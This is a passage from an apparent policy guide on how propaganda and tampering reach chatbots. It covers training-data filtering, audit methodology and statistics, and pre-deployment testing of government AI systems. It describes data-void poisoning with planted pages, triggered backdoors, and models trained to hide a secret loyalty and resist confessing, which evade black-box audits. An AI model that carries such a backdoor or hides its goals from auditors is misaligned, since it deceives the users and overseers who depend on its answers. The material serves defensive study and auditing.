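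Bergmanis and colleagues applied the topic filter only to Russian because of censorship. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where public opposition to the war in Ukraine can lead to 15 years in prison. A December 2022 law also widened the restrictions on what the Russian state calls LGBT propaganda. They argue that Russian text on these subjects reflects the state's view because the law suppresses other views, not because Russians all agree. A model trained on it would learn a false picture of Russian opinion.

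#### No measured effect

Nobody has measured whether the filtering changed TildeOpen's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a second version on the unfiltered text because of the computing cost. They also ran no tests of political bias, and they say the model may still sometimes reflect Russian propaganda. TildeOpen predicted text better than three similar models in Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, tested as a group. That suggests the filter did not ruin its Russian, but the test did not measure how the model answers questions about the war.

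A smaller comparison would be affordable. Graf and colleagues trained each of their 1.3-billion-parameter models in about nine hours on four servers. A developer could train two models of that size, one with the deleted 5 per cent and one without, and ask both in Russian about the war. The result might not hold for a model more than twenty times larger, but it would be the first direct evidence of whether such a filter works.

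### Who decides what counts as propaganda

The case against filters like Tilde's is that they give a developer political power that few people will notice. People using a chatbot cannot see which documents its developer deleted, or what the model might have said if it had learned from them, so they are less able than newspaper readers to notice bias and switch to another source.

The topic filter is especially open to this objection because it sorts documents by subject, not viewpoint. A Kremlin editorial about the war and an exile's essay against it use many of the same words. Meduza, an independent Russian-language news site in Latvia, reports on the war constantly, so the filter probably removed its articles too, along with historians' accounts of Stalin's deportations and advice forums for gay teenagers. Losing dissenting voices is a serious fault in a filter meant to correct for censorship.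 Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums.

The choice of which language to filter is also disputable. Bergmanis and colleagues say that people writing in the model's other languages can express a range of views. But those languages include Turkish, and Turkey's press is also under heavy state pressure. Waight and colleagues found that chatbots tend to be more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with little press freedom, so the argument for filtering Russian applies to those languages too.

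Governments will not agree on a definition that developers could adopt. The EU's sanctions list names Russian state outlets, while a developer following Russian law would have to remove very different pages. In the United States, the NSA tells developers to remove inaccurate information where they can. The same guidance quotes an executive order requiring government AI to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Critics could cite that order against almost any filter for political content. NCSC-NZ warns data reviewers not to introduce bias themselves, but it does not explain how they could detect their own bias.

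Removing documents does the most damage in small languages. Tilde deleted 5 per cent of its Russian documents, roughly 4 billion tokens if they were of average length. That is more than all the distinct Macedonian text in its corpus (3.6 billion tokens). In Uyghur, deleting every outlet under state control could remove up to 18 per cent of the web pages, including those of Radio Free Asia, which reports critically on China.

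Tilde's defenders can fairly reply that leaving the data alone is also a political choice. The Russian state has already filtered the data by threatening people with prison, and a developer who trains on what remains passes that censorship on. This is a strong reason to correct the imbalance, but a weaker reason to delete whole subjects, since deletion removes the surviving dissent along with the propaganda.

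A list of named websites is easier to defend if the developer publishes it with a reason for each entry. An editor who thinks her site is on the list by mistake can then object, and a researcher can check whether the developer applied the same rule to other governments. But publishing the list also shows campaigns which sites they need to replace. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filtering methods secret for a similar reason. This risk is small for well-known state outlets, whose operators can already see that governments have sanctioned the outlets.

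### Alternatives to removing text

A developer who is unsure about a source can keep its text and limit its influence. Someone still has to decide which sources to treat differently, but a wrong decision does less harm when the text stays in the corpus.

#### Down-weighting

Down-weighting means using a source less often in training. Suppose there are 1,000 pages about the war in Ukraine in a small language, and 800 of them come from one network. If the team gives those 800 a weight of 0.1, each has a one in ten chance of being selected. About 80 enter the training data alongside the other 200 pages, so the network's share falls from 80 per cent to 29 per cent.

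Down-weighting works better against slanted text than against backdoors, which seem to depend on the number of planted documents. An attacker with 10,000 documents at a weight of 0.1 would get about 1,000 into the corpus, four times as many as the experiments needed.

Many developers do the opposite in small languages, repeating scarce text to make up for the shortage. Tilde repeated its Macedonian text about 2.3 times on average, so any planted Macedonian page that passed the filters would have counted more than twice. A developer could repeat only the sources it has checked.

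#### Labelling

A developer could also add a line to each document naming its publisher and any known sponsor. An article from Allyvia, for example, might begin "Published by Clock Tower X on behalf of the State of Israel". The notice in the site's footer may never reach the training data, because extraction programs try to discard footers.

Labelling preserves text that a model may need. A chatbot trained without Russian propaganda may be worse at explaining it to a teacher or recognising it for a fact-checker. But copies on blogs and forums carry no label, and it is uncertain whether a model trained on labelled text would name the sponsor when it repeats the sponsor's claims to a user.

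#### Counter-sources

The third alternative is to add more text from other sources. In May 2025, the NSA recommended adding enough clean data to outnumber the planted samples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues have undermined this advice for backdoors.

The advice makes more sense for beliefs, where planted claims compete with other accounts. A developer could license a public broadcaster's archive, or translate independent reporting into a language that has little of it. This costs more than deleting files, and the developer still has to choose whose reporting to add, but it helps with data voids, which deletion makes worse.

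### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance is much more specific about tampering than about propaganda. In a catalogue of attacks written for NIST, the US standards agency, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) recommend that dataset publishers issue fingerprints of their data and that developers check their downloads against them. They add that developers can try to filter out poisoned samples, but that finding them in a large corpus "may be very difficult". The NSA likewise calls filtering at web scale a best-effort task and says it can't yet prescribe precise methods.

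The newest guidance is a March 2026 guide that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised with agencies from seven other countries. It advises organisations to put outside data on an isolated system, scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move it to their own systems only after it passes. Such a scan should find malware hidden in a file, but it is unlikely to find a fluent article that misrepresents a war.

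The NSA advises organisations that cannot check web data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. A small public body could follow this advice by training only on its own documents, but it would probably start from a model that another company had trained on the web. The NSA therefore suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate stating that a model's training data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate gives limited assurance, because a developer could sign it honestly while its training data contained material from a campaign that nobody had yet discovered.

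## Measure whether a campaign is changing what chatbots say

Screening training data doesn't catch pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web, so a defender has to check the chatbot's answers too. An audit does this by asking one or more chatbots a fixed set of questions and recording their answers.

The best-known audits of Russian influence on chatbots report very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that chatbots supported such claims in only 5 per cent of answers. The Global Disinformation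 Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 per cent. Much of the difference comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure, so an auditor should settle both before collecting any answers.

### Choose the questions

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether chatbots repeat the false claim that it has withdrawn its measles vaccine. It could ask in three ways:

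- a neutral question: "Is the measles vaccine still available?"
- a leading question, which assumes that the claim is true: "Why did the ministry withdraw the measles vaccine?"
- a request for propaganda: "Write a news report about the ministry's withdrawal of the measles vaccine."

The neutral question is probably closest to what most people would ask. The leading question tests whether a chatbot corrects a user's mistake. The request for propaganda mainly tests the chatbot's safeguards, since even a model never exposed to the claim could write the report. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, a regular audit, uses all three for every claim.

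The wording of a question makes a large difference to which sources chatbots cite. In *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. They cited Russian state-linked sources 11 per cent of the time for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

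Critics say that leading questions provoke the failures they are meant to measure. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some real users arrive with assumptions, and that propagandists ask chatbots to write falsehoods. Both points are fair, and an auditor can address both by reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of question, because a single combined rate depends on how many of each kind the auditor asked.

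### Add controls

A high rate doesn't show that a campaign caused it, because the chatbot may do just as badly on subjects no campaign has touched. As a control, the ministry should also ask about similar false claims that no known campaign has spread, such as old rumours about school meals. Suppose that between March and September the share of answers repeating the vaccine claim rises from 5 to 12 per cent, while the share repeating the school-meal rumours rises from 4 to 10 per cent. The increases are similar, at 7 and 6 points, so the most likely cause is a change in the chatbot that affected both.

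Search engines are another useful comparison, because people who don't use a chatbot will probably use one. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, using 30 questions based on recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Search engines returned a first page containing only false information more often than chatbots failed to challenge a claim. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Both chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them, so without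 the comparison a reader might have blamed AI for a problem that web search already had.

The audit should cover the languages the campaign publishes in and at least one it doesn't. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but did not test Russian. A later study of the Latvian election found by far the highest rate in Russian. Translating the answers, as Waight and colleagues did, also helps by hiding the question's language from the judges.

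### Separate web search from training

The ministry should ask each question with web search on and again with it off, using the same model. If the false claim appears only when search is on, it probably came from a retrieved page. The ministry can then look for the claim in the pages the chatbot found.

If the claim also appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training, or it may just be accepting the premise of a leading question. The ministry can test for the second possibility by asking about a claim that nobody has published, for example "Why did the ministry withdraw the mumps vaccine?" If the model accepts the invented mumps claim as often as the measles claim, its answers are not evidence that planted text reached it.

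Dates can also rule training out, if the story first appeared after the model's training data ends.

Many chatbot apps do not let users switch search off. Programming interfaces, which let other software send questions to a model, often do, but their answers may differ from the app's. Alyukov and colleagues used the public websites to see what ordinary users see. An auditor who also wants to find the cause can use the app to measure what people see and the programming interface to trace where it came from.

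The audits discussed here mostly tested chatbots that were searching the web, so they measure retrieval far better than training. A low rate in one of these audits does not show that the training data is clean.

### Repeat the questions and record the settings

Chatbots generate their answers partly at random, so an auditor who asks a question only once can be misled. GDI asked Mistral Large, a French model, eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported that it had, but GDI says it had not. One answer said there was no evidence for the claim. Others repeated it with a warning, attributed it to the Russian defence ministry without comment, or stated it as fact.

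Some chatbots answer more consistently than others. Alyukov and colleagues asked four separate copies of each chatbot the same 13 questions. Copies of the same chatbot sometimes differed in whether they supported a false claim. This happened in 3 to 4 per cent of cases for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, and in 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The auditor should record the exact model version, the date, the location and the type of account. Alyukov and colleagues report in an appendix, *Model comparison* (2025), that ChatGPT-4o supported false claims in 6 per cent of its answers and the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini in none. Grok-3 did so in 10 per cent and the older Grok-2 in none. Each of these differences comes from only about three answers, but a report that named just "ChatGPT" or "Grok" would hide them.

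Companies also change their products while an audit is running. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR passed on to Microsoft. This protects anyone who types exactly those questions, but may not help someone who words them differently. If a company can prepare for every question, a better score on the next audit may show only that it changed how its product handles those questions.

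But secrecy also makes results hard to check. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for publishing neither its full set of questions nor its rules for judging answers. NewsGuard says it gives researchers examples on request. A ministry could publish most of its questions after each round, hold back a random fifth to reuse in the next, and let an outside researcher inspect all of them.

### Decide what counts as repeating a claim

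An auditor has to record separately what an answer does with the claim and what it does with the source. For the claim, five categories cover most cases:

| Category | Example answer |
|---|---|
| States it as true | "The ministry withdrew the vaccine in May." |
| Attributes it without comment | "According to Health Daily, the ministry withdrew the vaccine in May." |
| Repeats it with a warning | "Health Daily reports a withdrawal, but I found no confirmation." |
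| Rebuts it | "The vaccine is still available. The story of a withdrawal is false." |
| Gives no answer | "I can't help with that question." |

The measured rate of misinformation can change several-fold depending on which answers the auditor counts. GDI counted any answer that repeated a claim, even with a warning, and reported 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 71 per cent for Mistral Large. Claude presented the claim as true in only 28 per cent of those answers and Mistral in 48 per cent, or about 20 per cent and 34 per cent of all answers. NewsGuard also counts answers that repeat a claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

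Refusals should be counted separately because they can move a trend in either direction. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, about double the rate of the year before. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero as chatbots gained web search. With no refusals, the other 65 per cent of answers would have debunked the claim, up from roughly half the year before. Chatbots were therefore giving both more false answers and more correct ones, because they had stopped refusing.

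*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into four categories by how they treat a source page. An answer can use the page's content without linking to it, cite the page with a link, list the link without using the content, or do none of these. Counting only links would miss answers that use the content without linking to it. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the text of the answers.

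A web address also doesn't always show who wrote the page. Maristany de las Casas reports that ChatGPT, in three languages, cited an RT article from an Azerbaijani site that had republished it. The Decoder reports that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites, it began to draw on Pravda's posts on the Russian social network VK.

A chatbot can cite a Russian state source without making a false claim. In one answer about how Latvia elects its parliament, Claude drew on material from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian official sources contain the same information. An auditor would be wrong to count this as repeating propaganda, but also wrong to ignore that Claude used a Russian state body as a reference on Latvian elections.

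### Work out how many answers are needed

Suppose the ministry collects 200 answers and 10 repeat the false claim. The rate is 5 per cent, but another 200 answers would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 3 to 9 per cent. If the next round gives 8 per cent, the ministry can't tell whether the true rate has changed.

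To detect a change, it has to decide in advance how large a change it cares about. This formula gives n, the number of answers needed in each round to detect a rise from rate a to rate b, where p is the average of the two:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent requires an n of about 435, while detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent requires about 8,200. An audit of a few hundred answers can therefore detect a large change but not a small one.

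These figures assume that all the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. If the ministry asks 20 questions ten times each, all 10 hits could come from a single question. The ministry would then have found a problem with one question in twenty, but would know little about the questions it didn't ask. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r measures how alike the repeated answers are, from 0 to 1. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 200 answers provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1 to 17 per cent. Once each question has a few repeats, new questions are usually more useful than further repeats.

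Splitting the results leaves few answers in each group. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims in 10 per cent of answers and Gemini in 16.67 per cent. NewsGuard's method gives each chatbot 30 questions, so that is three answers for Claude and five for Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A ministry that wants separate results for Romanian, for neutral questions and for search switched off should choose the comparison that matters most and collect enough answers for it.

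### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no useful response in 18.22 per cent (infoDOCKET, 2025). NewsGuard usually tests each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, a leading question and a request for propaganda. That would have produced 450 answers, and the percentages fit that total, so the 33.55 per cent figure probably combines all three.

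Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots 13 questions in English from Manchester and Bern on a single day in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four did both. *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025) sorts the questions into three groups. Five came from NewsGuard's report, including one on whether Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Three asked about well-known claims, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five asked about obscure ones, such as that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia.

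The choice of subjects does not explain why this study's rate was so low, since ten of the 13 questions were fairly obscure. Neutral wording probably helped lower the rate. Every question asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which encourages a chatbot to check. The narrower definition of a failure also lowered the rate, and the timing may have too. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading and says that chatbots do better later, once fact-checkers have published rebuttals. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test more than six weeks after NewsGuard published its report.

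GDI, by contrast, selected claims that appear on pro-Kremlin sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. It collected 128 answers on contested or false claims from each of two models. Selecting claims this way is a good test of how chatbots behave when they find only poor sources, but it doesn't show how often people ask such questions. It also makes it harder to establish whether a claim is true. When the only reports about a front-line village come from the Russian defence ministry, the lack of other coverage is a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't prove it false.

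*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examines the sources chatbots cited rather than the claims they made. For the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, the researchers collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's October 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI summaries. Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda, reports in *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) that they asked 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks before and after the vote. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian.

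Whether a source counts as "influenced" is a matter of judgement. The most cited source, bb.lv, is a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives. The figures fall to 17.8, 6.6 and 1.4 per cent when only sources owned by hostile states are counted. The gap between languages remains under either definition, and it appeared in 52 of the 54 questions, so it was not caused by a few unusual ones. The rate also varied by assistant. In Russian, it was 57.5 per cent for Gemini and 16.8 per cent for OpenAI's search, although both had the same web to search.

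This table sets the main designs side by side:

| Audit | Questions | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | Claim repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, mostly on obscure claims | Claim confirmed | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine; one-third neutral | Russian state-linked source cited | 18% |
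| NPR | 30 recent false claims in the news | Claim debunked by chatbots | About 75% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claim repeated, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 54 questions on the Latvian election | Hostile-state source cited | 34.6% in Russian, 4.0% in Latvian |

One chatbot could produce all three headline figures without any change in its behaviour, depending only on how many of an audit's questions are about data voids. Suppose it repeats false claims in 2 per cent of answers on well-covered subjects and 70 per cent of answers on data voids. If one question in twenty is about a data void, an audit would find false claims in about 5 per cent of answers. If nine in twenty are, it would find them in about 33 per cent, and if all of them are, in 70 per cent.

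Google made a related objection to NPR's test, saying that such questions are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. This is a good reason not to read these rates as the share of all answers that contain propaganda, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because a campaign may itself draw attention to a rare question.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, and they find little evidence of successful grooming. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were responses to the researchers' own questions about obscure claims. None were responses to questions about the three well-known claims. The researchers argue that if flooding the web had changed chatbots generally, Pravda would also appear in answers to ordinary questions about the war. They add that a campaign trying to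 exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, which the network does not do.

The evidence does show where Pravda's pages appear in chatbots' answers. But a data void explains why a chatbot picks up a page, while grooming concerns why somebody published it, so both can apply to the same answer. If TigerWeb publishes enough articles on every subject, some will fill data voids even if it isn't targeting them. Lawfare treats some failures as an accidental result of stories spreading across the web and others as the result of deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a campaign that targets voids.

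Guerra and colleagues have since shown that creating a void on purpose can work. An attacker can make one by coining a term. For example, a seller could invent a supplement called "Ulvexa", publish the only page about it and urge parents on a forum to look it up. The researchers invented or selected 56 subjects with little reliable coverage, published a single page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of answers, and in 42.3 per cent when the researchers used an established site or a new one that they had submitted to search engines. Only 26.8 per cent of the answers that used or cited the page carried a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly. These results apply only if the attacker has already persuaded people to search for the right words, which may be the harder part.

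The Harvard study was also a one-day test of chatbots with web search, so it left a slower kind of grooming largely untested. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, says the aim of this grooming is to make false claims gradually look widely corroborated to models that keep being updated. Waight and colleagues' comparisons between languages are better evidence about training, but they cover state media, not Pravda.

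The Latvian results support Alyukov and colleagues on Pravda but not on data voids. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of 4,531 citations to hostile sources, or 1 per cent, were to the Pravda network. The assistants cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and other long-established sites far more often. Yet these sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. They were in 54.3 per cent of answers about history, language and minorities, and in 80 per cent of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7 per cent for a more neutral question about minority-language rights. The assistants seem to have preferred Russian state sources when someone wrote in Russian, a preference that doesn't depend on a data void or a new campaign.

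This study also shows how a control can overturn a conclusion, in this case that Russia seemed to be targeting Latvia. Before the centre published its results, its director, Jānis Sārts, said that someone had most likely acted deliberately to poison language models ahead of the Latvian election. According to Jauns.lv's *Sārts brīdina*, he based this on a test in another country that had found no such influence. But in the published report's comparison with Sweden's election, 20.9 per cent of Russian-language answers also cited hostile-state sources, against 0.1 per cent of Swedish answers. Rates below 1 per cent in Arabic and Somali suggest that the problem is specific to Russian, not common to minority languages.

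Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found no rise before the Latvian vote, which is evidence against a last-minute campaign. It does not rule out an earlier one, because pages that were online throughout the ten weeks might not have caused a rise during them. Claude also almost stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti shortly before the election, which could have hidden a small rise in the other assistants.

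Most of the answers to factual questions that the researchers could check were accurate, so the main problem was that the chatbots rarely disclosed when they drew on Russian state media. Of 773 answers that drew on selected state outlets, only 42 named the outlet in the text, according to Defence24. For the rest, a voter would have had to open the links to learn the source.

### Be ready for breaking news

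A false story can do damage before anyone rebuts it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before the social network X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for using fake whistleblowers.

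The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter, so an auditor should check whether the cited pages support the answer. The chatbots were asked whether anyone had accused Talarico, so an answer could truthfully say yes and still mislead by leaving out that the video was fake. The coding therefore needs a category for answers that repeat a claim without comment.

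The Council on Foreign Relations says that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. The false answers appeared within a day, so they almost certainly came from web search rather than from training.

A monthly audit could miss such an episode. An election authority can write question templates in advance, such as "Has [candidate] been accused of [offence]?", and put them to the main chatbots every few hours once a false story starts to spread. The results would show when the chatbots begin to correct the story.

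### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

All these audits measure how chatbots respond to an auditor's questions. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that real users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate is the product of four quantities, each of which rests on a weak assumption.

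To estimate news visits, the group multiplied each country's population by the share of people who told a survey that they used chatbots for news, and counted one visit per person per month. Many people surely visit more often, which makes the estimate too low. Four visits a month would raise the total to about two million. But the group also applied the survey's percentage to everyone, including small children, which inflates the estimate.

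**The share about Ukraine** comes from Google Trends, which shows how popular search topics are relative to one another. The group illustrates the method with an imaginary world that has only two search topics. In reality, the result depends heavily on which other topics the researchers include, and a short list would make Ukraine's share too large. People may also ask chatbots about different things than they search for on Google.

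**Answers per visit.** The group used the average number of questions per chatbot visit from a study that covered all topics, not just news. It suspects that conversations about news are longer, but they could just as easily be shorter, because someone might ask one question about the day's headlines and leave.

The 18 per cent share of answers with Russian influence comes from Maristany de las Casas, whose questions were two-thirds biased or malicious. Using the 11 per cent for neutral questions instead lowers the total to about 308,000. The share also includes answers that cite a Russian state-linked source, some of which may do so only to report what Moscow says. Only two of the links in that audit led to the Pravda network, so the total is almost no use for measuring LLM grooming.

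The total depends heavily on this last number. Using the 5 per cent of answers that supported a false claim in the Harvard study would give about 140,000, and using GDI's 70 per cent would give nearly two million. Neither rate is right for this estimate, because both audits chose their questions to test false claims, but the range shows that 504,060 is more exact than the estimate can support.

The American Sunlight Project calls its estimate a conservative baseline, but the specific errors it lists would all make the estimate too low, and it omits those that would make it too high. The estimate is best read as a rough indication that chatbots could give hundreds of thousands of such answers a month in the EU. A better estimate needs records of what people ask chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish these records in aggregated form. An auditor could then weight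 each question by how often users ask something similar.

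## Prepare a government system before it goes into use

An agency that buys an AI system usually gets a finished model and cannot inspect its training data, so it has to trust the developer to have screened that data. But the agency can test the model before relying on it, and it can limit what the system reads and does.

### The systems at stake

The US military's GenAI.mil shows how quickly officials can come to depend on such a system. The Pentagon opened the platform in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September a senior official said the platform had had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

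The War Department intends to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department's AI platform can handle sensitive but unclassified information. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that by July the platform also hosted more than 100,000 custom AI agents and that the department plans to extend it to higher classification levels.

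Anthropic's Claude is missing because of a contract dispute. Vincent reports that Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", and a federal judge ruled that designation illegal in August 2026. Such a label is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone has tampered with a model.

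Civilian officials have similar tools. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration opened USAi, which lets federal agencies use models from several companies. Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from government web pages, and began testing it with business users in late 2024. A shopkeeper who relies on a wrong answer could face a tax penalty.

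Suppliers' assurances mostly concern the data that officials enter into the system. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that the military's data will stay in a government environment and that the company will not train its public models on it. These promises protect the Pentagon's secrets but include no information about what OpenAI trained the model on.

### Three kinds of planted behaviour

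Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three kinds of behaviour that an attacker might plant in a model:

| Kind | Example | How detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | The model plays down one government's abuses whenever they come up | Fairly easy: ask many questions on the subject |
| Triggered backdoor | The model writes insecure code only when it recognises a government project | Hard without the trigger |
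| Hidden loyalty | The model looks for ways to help a particular politician or company, whatever the task | Hardest: it may have no fixed trigger or output |

Systematic bias is easy to find, but it is hard to agree on what counts as bias. The US State Department has a test that measures how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. Banerjee and Aarne want government buyers to demand neutrality, but they concede that deciding what is neutral always involves judgement and can become a political fight. An agency can avoid part of that fight by asking the model about similar acts by different countries and checking whether it applies the same standard to each.

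Someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that the developer's tests are unlikely to contain, such as the name of a government office. The backdoor could also require two signals at once, such as American-style code and a particular agency's name. An agency is better placed than the developer to find such triggers because it can test the model with its own templates, names and file formats.

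A model with a fully developed hidden loyalty would plan on its master's behalf and try to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet do this but might soon. Researchers have already built a model with a narrower hidden loyalty.

### What behavioural tests find

In a behavioural test, testers give a model inputs and study its answers. Any agency can run one, even on a model it can reach only over the internet.

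Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to favour one politician in certain conversations and behave normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out. They then tried five ways of exposing it, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. Without the politician's name, they detected it in 0 per cent of attempts, even when they used what they knew about which conversations set it off. With the name, the rate was 0 to 17 per cent, depending on the model and method.

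An automated auditor did better when it was given both the name and the conditions. But it then also drew answers that looked loyal from ordinary models, in 70 per cent of runs with the smallest one.

Checking the training data worked better. When planted conversations made up 12.5 per cent of the data, an AI model read a sample of 100 and gave seven its highest suspicion rating, and five of those seven were planted. A buyer usually can't run this check, but it can ask the developer to let an independent assessor do it.

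*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of behaviours. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to each hide one of 14 behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5 per cent of runs when the agent used chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent when it used the best tool, which had a second model write many passages for the suspect model to continue.

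The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it helped far less with models trained on sample conversations, especially when those models were then trained to resist confessing. Web pages planted by outsiders are more like the documents, so tampering by someone inside the company may be harder to find.

Even 58 per cent overstates how useful the method would be to an agency, which would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had none.

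### Searching inside the model

An agency that has the model's files can also examine its parameters and the calculations it makes while producing an answer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this. Backdoored models tend to memorise the text used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether each one triggers the backdoor. A real trigger makes the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt and produce unusually predictable output. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

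The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Because so few clean models were tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 25 per cent. Backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

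Microsoft also warns that the scanner cannot check a model that customers can reach only through a programming interface. An agency could run the scan itself on an open model such as Llama, but for a closed commercial model it would have to ask the vendor to run the scan or give an assessor access.

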